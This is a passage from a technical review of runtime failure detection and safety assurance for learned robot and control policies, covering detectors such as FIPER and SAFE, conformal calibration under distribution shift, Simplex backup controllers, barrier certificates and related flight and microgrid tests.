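A robot may still succeed when it sees an unfamiliar image, such as a towel of a new colour. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents FIPER, a detector that combines two signals and raises an alarm only if both exceed their thresholds.

The first signal measures how unfamiliar the images are. FIPER reuses the part of the policy that condenses images into a list of numbers and feeds this list to two further networks. One has fixed random weights, and the other is trained on successful runs to reproduce the first one's outputs. The second network matches the first closely only on inputs like those it was trained on, so FIPER uses the difference between their outputs as the signal.

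The second signal measures the policy's uncertainty about which action to take. FIPER samples a batch of action chunks for the same image, sorts the proposed positions into bins and computes their entropy, which is low when the positions fall in a few bins and high when they scatter. Variance would be misleading because a robot that can pass an obstacle on the left or the right may generate two tight groups of actions far apart. Their variance is large even though each action belongs to a clear plan, while their entropy stays low. FIPER adds up both signals over a short window of recent steps so that one odd image does not trigger an alarm.

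Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on five tasks: sorting blocks, stacking blocks, pushing a T-shaped object, folding a rope into a pretzel and pushing a chair. The last two used real robots. To provoke failures they changed the size of the blocks, the shape of the T, or the starting position of the rope or chair. They calibrated on 50 successful runs for each simulated task and 10 for each real one, and compared three kinds of threshold:

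| Threshold | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged | Average time of alarm, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal band over the whole run | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| One constant conformal threshold | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Separate quantile at each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |

FIPER's main reported result, in the last row, is a balanced accuracy of 78 per cent with an alarm after 30 per cent of the maximum run length. On the same tasks, FAIL-Detect's best signal reached a balanced accuracy of 69 per cent with an alarm after 35 per cent. But FIPER's best version uses a separate quantile at each moment, which limits false alarms at that moment and not over the whole run, since a successful run has many moments at which it could cross the threshold. The false-alarm guarantee therefore doesn't apply to this version, which flags a third of all successful runs. The conformal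 band has the guarantee and the same balanced accuracy, but it catches fewer failures, and later.

Even the band flagged 16 per cent of successful runs, although it was set to error rates averaging 5.5 per cent. The altered blocks and ropes account for at least part of the gap, because the guarantee covers only the conditions of the calibration runs. Römer and colleagues also trained the familiarity network on the calibration runs, and they acknowledge that a rigorous proof requires separate sets. There were also only ten calibration runs, which by the rank formula can support a guarantee of at most 10/11, or 91 per cent, even before the band method splits them into two groups.

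Results ranged from 66 per cent for sorting blocks to 96 per cent for pushing the chair. On average, combining the detectors was more accurate than using either signal alone. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) reports a similar benefit from pairing a check for inconsistent actions with one for stalled progress.

### SAFE: reading the policy's internal features

FIPER needs new calibration runs for every task. This is impractical for a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and can attempt tasks it never saw in training. According to *SAFE* (2025), such models succeed in 80 to 90 per cent of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 per cent at new ones. The paper introduces a detector, also called SAFE, for models attempting new tasks.

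SAFE reads the numbers in the model's last internal layer, just before the model turns them into an action. When the model is failing, these numbers tend to fall in the same region whatever the task. A small network converts them into a value between 0 and 1 at each step, and the running total is the failure score. SAFE trains this network on successful and failed runs from several tasks. Each run needs only a label of success or failure, without the time of failure. A conformal band from successful runs sets the alarm threshold.

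The tests covered three models, OpenVLA, π₀ and π₀-FAST, on simulated household and tabletop tasks, with some tasks held out. On the held-out tasks, SAFE had a ROC-AUC of 78.0, slightly below its 81.4 on familiar tasks. ROC-AUC is the probability, in per cent, that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one. The best alternative, which compares the internal features with stored examples, reached 73.9 on the held-out tasks. SAFE also ranked first on a real arm with 13 tasks, three of them held out.

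Römer and colleagues found that signals summed over a whole run identify failures mainly by their length, since failed attempts often last until time runs out. Summing contributes little to SAFE's result, however, because a second version that uses an LSTM and does not sum its outputs scored 77.0 on held-out tasks.

SAFE adds less than 1 millisecond per decision. Methods that sample many actions are much slower. Xu and colleagues measured 1.45 seconds per step for a method that draws 256 samples, compared with 0.04 seconds or less for their own signal.

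It is less clear how early SAFE's alarms come. In simulation, some came before the point at which a human observer judged that the run had failed. In the two failures shown from the real arm, the alarm came after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped from the gripper. *FailureSpot* (2026) grades detectors at every moment of a run as well as once per run, and the moment-by-moment grade penalises late alarms more directly.

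### What an alarm is worth

After an alarm, the robot can stop or hand control to a person or a backup controller. Whether this helps depends on how often the policy fails. Suppose it fails in 100 of 1,000 runs. At the rates in the table above, FIPER with separate quantiles would catch 91 of the failures and interrupt 315 successful runs, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. With the conformal band, it would catch 72 failures and interrupt 144 successful runs.

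If each stop takes 2 minutes of an operator's time, each failure takes 10, and every stop comes in time, the operator loses 902 minutes with the quantile version, 712 with the band, and 1,000 with no monitor. If a failure takes 30 minutes, the quantile version does better than the band, losing 1,082 minutes compared with 1,272. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates robot monitors similarly. It tries alternative interventions at different points of a run and tests whether acting on the alarm lowers the expected cost of completing the task. It also estimates how long a run stays recoverable, which depends on the interventions available and the time left.

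Counting rescued runs can exaggerate the benefit, because some runs would have recovered without help. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) found that, for a vision-language-action model in one setting, about two-thirds of the apparently rescued runs would have recovered anyway. It recommends a few hundred paired trials before deployment, in which the same scene is run with the correction and with a placebo.

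The simplest response to an alarm is to stop the robot. In the robot-arm test of *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026), an alarm sets the motion command to zero and locks the joint brakes. Without the monitor, 83 of 180 runs with a fault left the safe region. The monitor raised no alarms in fault-free runs.

The same work used the collected runs to retrain one system's policy together with the monitor's learned barrier function, and afterwards no run raised an alarm. This is weak evidence of a repair, because the test used the same starting states as before and the monitor had changed along with the policy. In another system, which had no controller to retrain, no run had ever left the safe region, so every alarm had been false. Retraining the barrier function alone removed these alarms.

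### Why a repair spoils the calibration

All the guarantees so far depend on future runs resembling the calibration runs. Xu and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. Their real robot had learned to fold a red towel and to wipe up spills with white or grey towels. They crumpled the red towel and put a blue spatula beside it, or gave the robot a green towel for the spill. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, most signals flagged most runs, including successful ones. In simulation, moving the camera by 10 centimetres degraded the alarms much less.

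*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) reports similar trouble with SAFE on a real arm with clutter, new objects and different lighting. For the π₀ model, SAFE's F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught, averaged 0.41 over a range of thresholds. Raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73, because nearly six in ten runs failed. F1 favors constant alarms because it doesn't count successful runs correctly left without an alarm, but a score of 0.41 still means that SAFE missed many failures, raised many false alarms, or both.

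Repairing a controller changes the conditions too. If the car's old controller braked early and gently and the retrained one brakes late and hard, a predictor trained on the old one will misjudge the new one's runs, even if the new controller is safer. The 1.8-metre margin may then be too small. A detector calibrated on successful runs may raise false alarms when the robot has learned a new way to succeed, because its behaviour no longer resembles those runs. With SAFE, retraining the policy also changes the internal features that the detector reads. Rajaprakash and colleagues use the same fixed policy for training, calibration and testing.

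Engineers can also spoil the calibration by training the repaired controller on the calibration runs. The new controller will then do unusually well in those situations, so rerunning them would give errors that are too small. Lukina (2023) points out in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback* that if the repair changes the safety requirement, the monitor has to change too.

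### Recalibrating after each change

The obvious remedy is to record new runs and reset the threshold. Xu and colleagues did this for each setting of their real robot because successful runs were slower and jerkier in unfamiliar conditions. A 95 per cent guarantee requires at least 19 new successful runs after every repair. If the robot succeeds in only a third of its attempts, it needs about 57 attempts, during which the monitor has no valid threshold.

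Rajaprakash and colleagues try to prepare for changes instead. They add distracting objects to the scene, reword the instructions, run the policy again and add these runs to the data used to train and calibrate the detector. On the real arm, this raised the F1 score for π₀ from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 achieved by the rule that always predicts failure. For π₀-FAST, it raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the rule's 0.77. The approach can only help with changes that resemble those the engineers thought of.

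Recalibration is harder still when the margin influences the controller. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) studies a car that plans a path around a pedestrian. The car predicts the pedestrian's path and stays outside a tube around the predicted path, whose radius is based on past prediction errors. Because the pedestrian reacts to the car, a new radius changes the car's path and therefore the pedestrian's behaviour. The errors measured under the old path then no longer apply.

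In their simulation the pedestrian was meant to stay inside the tube in 90 per cent of runs. With a radius calculated once and never updated, the share fell to nearly zero. With a new radius after every update, it also fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered only when the car's plan had stopped changing. (Leaving the tube is not the same as a collision, but it voids the guarantee.)

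### Margins that allow for a limited change

Another approach is to make the margin large enough in advance to cover some change. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the engineer knows a limit ε on the difference between the old and new distributions. One way to measure this difference is total variation, the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between the two. If no probability changes by more than ε, a margin that fails in at most δ − ε of the old runs fails in at most δ of the new ones. The rank in the sorted list therefore rises to ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉.

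With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, setting ε = 0.03 raises the rank from 95 to 98. If the 98th smallest error is 2.6 metres, the car with a forecast score of 2.5 metres, which passed before, now triggers an alarm. At ε = 0.04, the margin is the largest recorded error. At ε = 0.05, no finite margin exists, however many runs are recorded, so the monitor must raise an alarm every time.

Even a small shift can reach this limit. Zhao and colleagues simulated an arm that picks up a box from a random position in a square with 20-centimetre sides, then moved the square by 1 centimetre along both axes. The total variation between the two sets of starting positions is 0.0975, because the squares overlap in 90.25 per cent of their area. The prediction errors changed less, by an estimated 0.051. They used δ = 0.2, which is larger than both figures and so allows a finite margin. With the more usual δ = 0.05,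 the same shift would have ruled out any finite margin.

The engineer also has to know ε. Zhao and colleagues estimated it from 800 runs under each set of conditions, but anyone with 800 runs from the new conditions could recalibrate instead. They made the estimate to check their theory, and for practical use they suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter. The guarantee then depends on how well the engineer guesses ε. The theory held in a simple test with F-16 altitudes. When they increased the noise from 3 to 3.5 feet, the ordinary margin for the overall score missed its 80 per cent target, but the enlarged one met it.

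For detectors calibrated on successful runs, a larger margin means a higher alarm threshold, which reduces false alarms but misses more failures and delays the remaining alarms.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues base the extra margin on the size of each update. After each round, they measure the errors again and add the largest change in the pedestrian's path that the planned update could cause. If the old radius is r and the newly measured one is q, with q no larger than r, the next radius is (q + κr)/(1 + κ), where κ describes how strongly a change in radius affects the behaviour of others through the vehicle's plan. In a test with quadcopters, r was 8 metres, q was 1.31 metres and κ was 0.6, which gives a next radius of 3.82 metres. After five updates, the radius was about 1 metre.

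This rule kept the pedestrian inside the tube at the target rate in every round. Its radius settled at about 0.78, compared with 0.54 for the fixed radius that had lost its guarantee. The quadcopter test provides less evidence about safety, because there were no collisions under any of the rules, including those without the extra margin. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had learned to avoid collisions themselves. The proof that the radius settles requires κ below 1/3, so it does not cover the quadcopters, although their radius did settle.

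The method requires a limit on how strongly the plant and the pedestrian respond to a change of action. In a black-box setting, engineers can only estimate that limit from data. The updates in both tests were milder than a network repair, since they changed only one number in the planner, the radius. Retraining can change a network's actions a great deal in some states and hardly at all in others. To calculate the extra margin, an engineer would need to bound the largest of those changes before the repaired controller's first run.

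## Handing over to a backup controller and learning from it

An alarm threshold calibrated on recorded runs can lose its guarantee whenever engineers retrain the learned controller. An alarm stays valid after retraining if it depends only on whether a trusted backup controller could still bring the system to safety, because retraining does not change what the backup can do.

### Two controllers and a switching rule

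Lui Sha introduced the Simplex architecture to try out new control software safely. It consists of an untrusted controller that normally runs the plant, a trusted backup controller and a rule for switching between them. The backup is usually slower or more cautious, but engineers have verified that it keeps the plant safe when starting from any state in a certain set, called the recoverable region.

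*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a small rover whose backup controller brakes as hard as it can. The recoverable region contains the states in which the stopping distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. For the car heading for a wall, these are the states in which the gap exceeds v²/16.

The switching rule has to account for the next step. Suppose the car is 26 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it is in the recoverable region. But if the network holds the speed, the gap will be 24 metres at the next step, which is too late to start braking. Holding the speed is an unrecoverable action, so the backup takes over. To recognise such actions, engineers can simulate one step or compute every state the plant could reach in that step. They can also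 shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the state can move in one step.

This rule keeps the plant in the recoverable region whatever the network does. The proof requires a model of the plant but no knowledge of the network, so the method treats only the controller as a black box.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the Simplex design to neural networks controlling two real machines. In one, a motor must keep a rod balanced upright at the end of a rotating arm. They compute an instability index from the angles and speeds, which is below 1 inside an estimate of the recoverable region. The backup takes over when the index reaches 1 and hands control back when the index falls below 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents rapid switching. Computing the index takes less than half a microsecond.

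They left out the one-step prediction to save time, reasoning that their estimated region lies well inside the true one. The omission never caused a failure in their tests, but they acknowledge that a guarantee requires the prediction.

The other machine was a rover that drove along a corridor. Its backup reduced the speed limit in steps as obstacles came closer, and finally stopped the rover. At its top speed of about 3 m/s, the rover stopped before hitting a wall straight ahead. Nesti and colleagues chose smaller safety distances for the sides because larger ones would have caused many unnecessary stops in a corridor only two metres wide. They considered this acceptable because the network normally drove at no more than 1 m/s.

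Shielding is a related method that restricts which actions a learning system may take. Engineers model the plant as a finite set of states and actions. They delete the unsafe states, then keep deleting any state where every action could lead to a deleted one, until none are left to delete. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to a deleted state and substitutes a safe action. Phan and colleagues point out that a plant with continuous states first needs a finite approximation. Their rover has 36 state variables, including 32 distance readings, so even ten levels per variable would give 10³⁶ states.

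### Searching for a safe continuation

When nobody can compute a recoverable region in advance, a program can search for a way out during operation. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Runtime-Safety-Guided Policy Repair*, pair a neural network π with a safety controller that contains a model f of the plant. A function φ gives each state a score, which in their convention is zero or negative if the state is safe. At every step, the safety controller works through up to three stages:

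1. It simulates the network for T steps. If all the predicted states are safe, it applies the network's action.
2. Otherwise it fixes only the first action, u₀ = π(x₀), and searches for later actions u₁, …, u_{T−1} such that x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) and φ(x_t) ≤ 0 for t = 1, …, T. If it finds some, it still applies the network's action.
3. If it finds none, it drops the condition u₀ = π(x₀) and searches again. It then applies the first action of the safe sequence it finds.

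The second and third stages are feasibility problems, so the program can use any solution it finds. The second stage keeps the network in control for as long as possible. For example, when the car is 30 metres from the wall, a simulation of a network that never brakes ends in a crash. But the car could hold its speed for one more step and still stop, so the safety controller does not intervene yet.

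The search method starts from the simulated run and improves it through small changes. It can miss a safe sequence that is very different from that run, so it may intervene unnecessarily. If no safe sequence exists, it can still return an action that makes the violation less severe.

In a driving experiment by Zhou and colleagues, one evaluation of the network took 0.0003 seconds and solving a feasibility problem took 0.39 seconds on average. The table applies these times to a horizon of 2.5 seconds, the time the car needs to stop from 20 m/s. This horizon is 84 steps at the experiment's control interval of 0.03 seconds. The last row assumes that the second search takes as long as the first.

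| Result of the check | Computation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The simulated run is safe | 84 network evaluations | 0.025 s |
| The network's action has a safe continuation | The above and one search | 0.415 s |
| The network's action has none | The above and a second search | 0.805 s |

Only the first case fits within the control interval. In the last case, the car would travel 16 metres before the safety controller produced a substitute action. A simulator can wait for the result, but a real car would need a much faster solver or a plan prepared in advance.

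### A plan that ends in safety

The second problem is that the horizon can be too short. With a horizon of one second, the search accepts any plan that avoids the wall for one second. The car covers 16 metres in that time under full braking, so every check passes until the gap is down to about 16 metres, and the network may hold the car's speed until then. The safety controller then brakes fully, but the car still hits the wall at 12 m/s.

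*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) solves both problems by always keeping a safe plan in memory. At each step, the untrusted controller proposes an action and the backup controller extends it into a complete plan. A decision module simulates the plan and stores it if it is safe throughout and ends in a condition that is safe indefinitely, such as standing still. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the plant continues with the last stored plan.

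For the car, each plan could be "hold the speed for 0.1 seconds, then brake to a standstill". When the gap is 28 metres, this plan passes the check, because braking would begin at 26 metres. At the next step the same proposal fails, because braking would begin at 24 metres. The car therefore follows the stored plan, brakes from 26 metres and stops 1 metre from the wall.

The safety proof is by induction. If the first plan is permanently safe and the module replaces a plan only with another permanently safe one, the plant always has a safe plan to follow, even if both controllers are faulty. In ordinary Simplex, engineers must verify the backup beforehand, but here they only need to trust the model and the program that checks the plans.

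Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle. The backup used neural networks compressed from a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. When three aircraft relied on the networks alone, two came within 175 feet of each other, where anything under 500 feet counts as a near collision. With the plan check set to 1,500 feet, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet for three aircraft and 1,500.5 feet for fifteen.

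That half-foot margin is possible only because the simulated flight matched the model exactly. For a separate test with robots, Mehmood and colleagues computed all the positions that sensor errors or small disturbances could produce, which took about 2 milliseconds. The F-16 simulation takes longer. It runs at about 55 times real time for each aircraft, so one processor handling fifteen aircraft in turn can simulate about 7 seconds of flight in the two seconds between decisions. But at their starting speed, the aircraft need nearly a minute to reach the centre of the circle. If a check runs out of time, the aircraft follow the stored plan, which does not endanger them but makes no progress towards their destinations.

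### When no safe continuation exists

All these guarantees depend on the model's accuracy. On a wet road, where the car brakes at only 6 m/s², the stored plan ends in a crash at about 9 m/s. Engineers can plan for the lower braking rate, but then the backup intervenes earlier on dry roads too.

A safe continuation must also exist, and this requirement can be restrictive. In an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with diabetes, no controller can remove insulin that is already in the body. Phan and colleagues therefore use switching off the pump as the backup, which must happen before an excessive dose is delivered. When the search in Zhou and colleagues' method finds no safe sequence, it still gives a warning up to T steps before the predicted violation.

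Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, assume this condition in their proof. The system must start in a set of states from which the backup always has a safe action that keeps the system in the set. Their design tries to avoid unnecessary interventions. When the learned controller proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends back the violated constraint and requests another proposal. It overrides the learned controller only if the second proposal is also unsafe.

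The backup is also limited to protecting against hazards that engineers have specified. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), whose experiments include a pretrained driving network, found, for example, that monitoring the vehicle's immediate safety was not enough to keep its mission correct when high-level commands were faulty.

### Retraining on the interventions

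Frequent interventions take computing time and can make the vehicle jerk or slow down. Zhou and colleagues therefore use the interventions to repair the network, which requires access to its weights but not to its original training data.

The goal is to find weights for which the safety controller rarely changes the network's action. The printed definition mistakenly minimises the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 when the safety controller leaves the action unchanged, so the best network would be one that the safety controller always overrides. The surrounding text makes clear that the repair should maximise this value, which is equivalent to minimising the probability of a change.

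The simpler of the two methods, naive repair, runs the network together with the safety controller and records every state and the action applied there. If the safety controller intervened, the training algorithm fits the network to all the recorded actions, and the cycle repeats. The cycle stops when a batch of runs contains no intervention or after a set number of rounds.

The network then copies the safety controller's driving style as well as its safety. Zhou and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting loss of performance. If several interventions per run are likely, this bound grows with the square of the run's length. The bound is very loose. They scale the cost of each step to lie between 0 and 1, so the actual loss can grow at most in proportion to the length.

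Their second method, minimally deviating repair, looks for safe runs that the old network would have been most likely to produce. To give every run a probability, it treats the old network's output π₀(x) as the centre of a bell curve. The most probable safe run is then the one that minimises

Σ ‖u_t − π₀(x_t)‖²

where u_t is the action taken at step t. Suppose the old network would hold its speed, but the car has to lose 8 m/s within two seconds. Braking at 8 m/s² for one second adds 64 to the sum. Braking at 4 m/s² for both seconds adds only 16 + 16 = 32, so the method prefers the gentler correction if it is also safe.

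The algorithm begins with safe runs from a naively repaired network. It uses the plant model to adjust the states and actions in these runs so that they are closer to the old network's behaviour but still meet the safety requirement. It then retrains the network on the adjusted runs and applies naive repair again in case retraining has made the network unsafe. It repeats these steps until the deviation from the old network's behaviour stops shrinking.

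### A mountain car and an icy roundabout

The first test was a standard benchmark in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. With the original network, the car reached the top in 83.8 steps on average but exceeded a newly imposed speed limit on arrival. It needed 89.3 steps after naive repair and 84.9 after minimally deviating repair. With the second network, the car kept to the limit in all runs without any intervention.

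In the second test, a network trained on human driving steered a simulated car round a roundabout at 8 m/s. Zhou and colleagues then added a patch with no friction, which made the car skid out of its lane. The car had to return to the lane within five seconds. The safety controller used only a simple approximate model of the car.

| Controller | Average speed | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre | Steps to finish |
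|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no ice | 8.0 m/s | 7.1 m/s | 0.27 m | 396 |
| Original, ice | 8.0 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m | 420 |
| Original with safety controller, ice | 7.1 m/s | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m | 454 |
| Naive repair, ice | 7.5 m/s | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m | 440 |
| Minimally deviating repair, ice | 7.9 m/s | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m | 413 |

The safety controller brought the car back but almost stopped it on the way, and the naively repaired network learned much of this behaviour. The minimally deviating network kept its speed and stayed closer to the lane centre than the safety controller did, perhaps because it could start correcting before an intervention was needed. Zhou and colleagues plot the interventions before repair but don't give a count. Naive repair took five rounds to produce a network that needed no interventions, and the minimally deviating network needed none either.

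They then removed the ice. The naively repaired car still steered inwards where the ice had been and briefly crossed the inner edge of its lane, which the original network had not done. The other repaired car stayed in its lane. The experiment does not show how either network would cope with ice somewhere else. Both networks take the car's position as input, so they could have learned the location of the patch instead of how to recover from a skid.

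### Retraining while the backup drives

The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues retrains the network during operation. While the backup controls the plant, the network keeps proposing actions in "shadow mode", and a simulator computes what each one would have done in the next step. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the network to earn higher rewards, with a large penalty for unrecoverable actions. When the plant is far enough from danger, the retrained network takes over again.

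In one experiment, the rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. During 10,000 runs, the backup took over in 456 and the network received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from before and after these updates, without the backup, from the same 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Even three million more samples of ordinary training helped less, probably because most did not come from the situations in which the network was failing.

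The artificial pancreas experiment started with a deliberately undertrained network that produced an unrecoverable action in each of 1,000 test runs. After retraining, the network produced none.

Another of their experiments seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues. When they trained a network to balance a pendulum and replaced each unrecoverable action with the backup's action, the network later made unrecoverable choices in all 1,000 test runs. When they instead penalized the network for its own bad actions, it made none. But the two methods use the backup's actions differently. Naive repair trains the network directly to copy the backup's action. In reinforcement learning, the network has to learn from rewards which actions are good, and it can't learn that bad actions are bad if the training data leave them out. Phan and colleagues avoid copying for a different reason: the network might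 also adopt the backup's poor performance, as happened on the icy roundabout.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) derives its switching rule from a barrier function. It recommends training on the backup's actions because this is less demanding than shadow mode, which needs a simulator.

### Why the backup has to stay

The safety proof covers only the combination of network, backup and switching rule, so it no longer applies without the backup. After a successful repair the backup may hardly ever act, and removing it would save hardware and computing time, but the only remaining evidence of safety would be the network's test record.

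That record can be short. Zhou and colleagues end naive repair after a batch without interventions, which was 20 runs for the mountain car and 10 for the roundabout. Ten clean runs are compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a network that needs an intervention in up to 26 per cent of runs. For 20 runs the figure is 14 per cent. The retrained rover had a longer test, and it still chose an unrecoverable action in 8 of 1,000 runs. At 100 runs a day, that is nearly one a day. (Not every unrecoverable action would end in a collision, since the rover's rule includes a safety distance of 0.2 metres.)

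A longer test would not guarantee that a repaired controller is safe, because conditions change. The naively repaired car passed its test on ice but left its lane when the ice disappeared. Retraining also doesn't help in the worst case, because a safety controller that intervenes once a year still has to produce its action in time.

### Flight tests and aviation standards

Aviation engineers call this approach run-time assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed recent flight test, which consisted of five flights of the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16, in September 2024. A human pilot acted as the untrusted controller. The system repeatedly simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn, to determine how close the aircraft is to a state from which the turn would no longer be safe. It mixes the pilot's command with the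 backup's, giving the backup more weight as the aircraft approaches that state, rather than switching abruptly.

The pilot deliberately tried to break through altitude limits and the border of a restricted area, and the system prevented this in all 14 tests. The measured g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responded to commands in a more complicated way than the model assumed. When the pilot kept pushing against the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the system. Singletary and colleagues designed the system for AI pilots as well, but these flights did not test one.

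Learned controllers have flown under other protections. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, report that reinforcement-learning agents flew a large military drone in July 2023, after a systematic hazard analysis. The X-62A has carried machine-learning models since an upgrade in 2022. The aircraft's "safety trips", which date from the 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, according to the aviation news site The Air Current. In February 2026 a learned agent flew the X-62A through evasive manoeuvres against simulated missiles. BoltFlight's *Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* (2026) describes the agent as supervised and "overrideable" throughout. These flights show that learned controllers can operate within such limits, but they do not measure how often a backup would have to take over.

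The main technical standard for the approach is ASTM F3269. The first version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), applies to aircraft systems in general and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to proving during design that a complex function is safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) had already interpreted "complex function" in the first version to include learned components.

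The ASTM standard requires the run-time assurance components, rather than the network, to meet whatever level of assurance a safety assessment calls for. Ancel (2022), in NASA work on small drones, adds that the monitor should be independent of the system it monitors, less complex and less likely to fail. A switching rule based on stopping distance easily meets the requirement for simplicity. A program that solves a nonlinear optimisation problem at every step, such as the safety controller of Zhou and colleagues, would meet this requirement less easily.

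According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for critical engineering work, the aerospace bodies SAE and EUROCAE are still developing a joint process standard for the learned components themselves.

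## Barrier functions that do not certify the learned controller

The Simplex architecture needs a recoverable region and a rule for recognising actions that would leave it. A barrier function can supply both if someone proves it valid for the backup controller. Engineers also use barrier functions without proof, as a formula for correcting a network's actions. Two systems that use barrier functions can therefore have very different levels of assurance.

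| Use of the barrier function | What somebody has proved | Effect of retraining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate for the learned controller | The network keeps the plant safe | Needs a new proof |
| Certificate for a backup only | The backup keeps the plant safe from every state in a known region | None, the proof still holds |
| Unproved candidate that filters actions | Nothing about the closed loop | None, there was no proof to lose |

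The word "candidate" comes from *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026), a critical review of barrier functions in robotics. Kim argues that authors often cite the safety theorem without checking its conditions, and so assume the safety they set out to prove.

### A microgrid with a proved backup

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) proves a certificate only for the backup controller. A microgrid is a small electricity network that can run with or without the main grid. The one in the paper combines solar panels, a diesel generator and a battery, and is modelled in an industry-standard power simulator. A neural network controls the voltage from the solar panels, which must stay within 3 per cent of 480 volts. The backup is a droop controller, a classical design for regulating voltage.

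An optimisation program finds the certificate h. It starts from a small region that is provably safe under the backup and enlarges it step by step. The resulting h is a polynomial with 41 to 92 terms, depending on the number of power sources.

The backup can keep the voltage safe from any state where h is above zero. The network's action is therefore acceptable if h stays above zero until the next control step, 3.2 milliseconds later. Computing every state the plant could reach in that time would be slow, so Damare and colleagues forecast h with a Taylor polynomial:

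ĥ = h + h′η + h″η²/2 + … + h⁽ⁿ⁾ηⁿ/n!

Here η is the length of the control step, and the derivatives describe how h changes if the plant receives the proposed action. Unlike TPM, which estimates the derivatives from past readings, this forecast includes the new action, but it requires the plant's equations.

By Taylor's theorem, the forecast's error is at most λ, which is ηⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1)! times the largest possible size of the next derivative. The backup takes over if ĥ − λ ≤ 0. It also takes over if the state could leave the preset operating limits during the step, because λ is valid only within them.

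For the car heading for a wall, h is the gap minus the stopping distance, d − v²/16. Suppose the car travels at 20 m/s, the network proposes to accelerate at 3 m/s², and a step lasts 0.1 seconds. The first derivative of h is −27.5 m/s, so h falls by 2.75 metres over the step in a first-degree forecast. The second derivative is −4.125 m/s², which gives λ = 0.02 metres. The backup therefore takes over if h is 2.77 metres or less, a gap of 27.77 metres or less at this speed.

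The published proof has a small gap. It evaluates the forecast only at the end of the 3.2-millisecond step, so it does not rule out h dipping below zero and recovering before then. Using the polynomial's lowest value during the step would close the gap.

### Attacks on the neural controller

A switching rule that acts too early wastes the network's abilities. To measure how early the rule acts, Damare and colleagues replaced the network with a controller that steadily raised the voltage. Over 100 runs, the backup took over at 492.1 volts on average, just below the limit of 494.4. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit about three steps (9 milliseconds) later.

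The real network needed no intervention in its ordinary test runs. With only the solar panels and the main grid, it brought the voltage to its target in 67.5 milliseconds on average, compared with 102.3 for the backup.

An attack program then tested the network by shifting a starting state slightly in a direction that should make the network's action worse, and checking whether the new action triggered the switching rule. In 100,000 starting states for each of three microgrid configurations, it found 8, 6 and 5 successful attacks. The network alone broke the voltage limit in all 19 cases, although its ordinary runs had shown no fault. With the switching rule, the voltage always stayed within the limits, and the network regained control after 7 to 19 steps on average.

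Damare and colleagues also retrained the network while the backup was in control. Control returns to the network once h is large enough to stay positive for about m more steps at its current rate of change. With m set to 3 or 4, the retrained network caused no violations from any of the attacked states, but with m = 2 it still caused violations from some of them. The attacked states were the same ones that had triggered the retraining, so the test does not show how the network would handle new attacks.

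The certificate depends on the plant's equations. The simulated voltage differed by up to 0.21 per cent from the voltage those equations predicted. The theorem does not allow for such a difference, and Damare and colleagues leave noise and uncertain equations to future work.

A certificate for a backup can itself be a neural network. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes one with a formal proof that the backup never leaves the safe region. A filter then uses the known plant equations to predict one step ahead. It can protect any controller and needs no optimisation during operation.

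### Deriving a filter for the car

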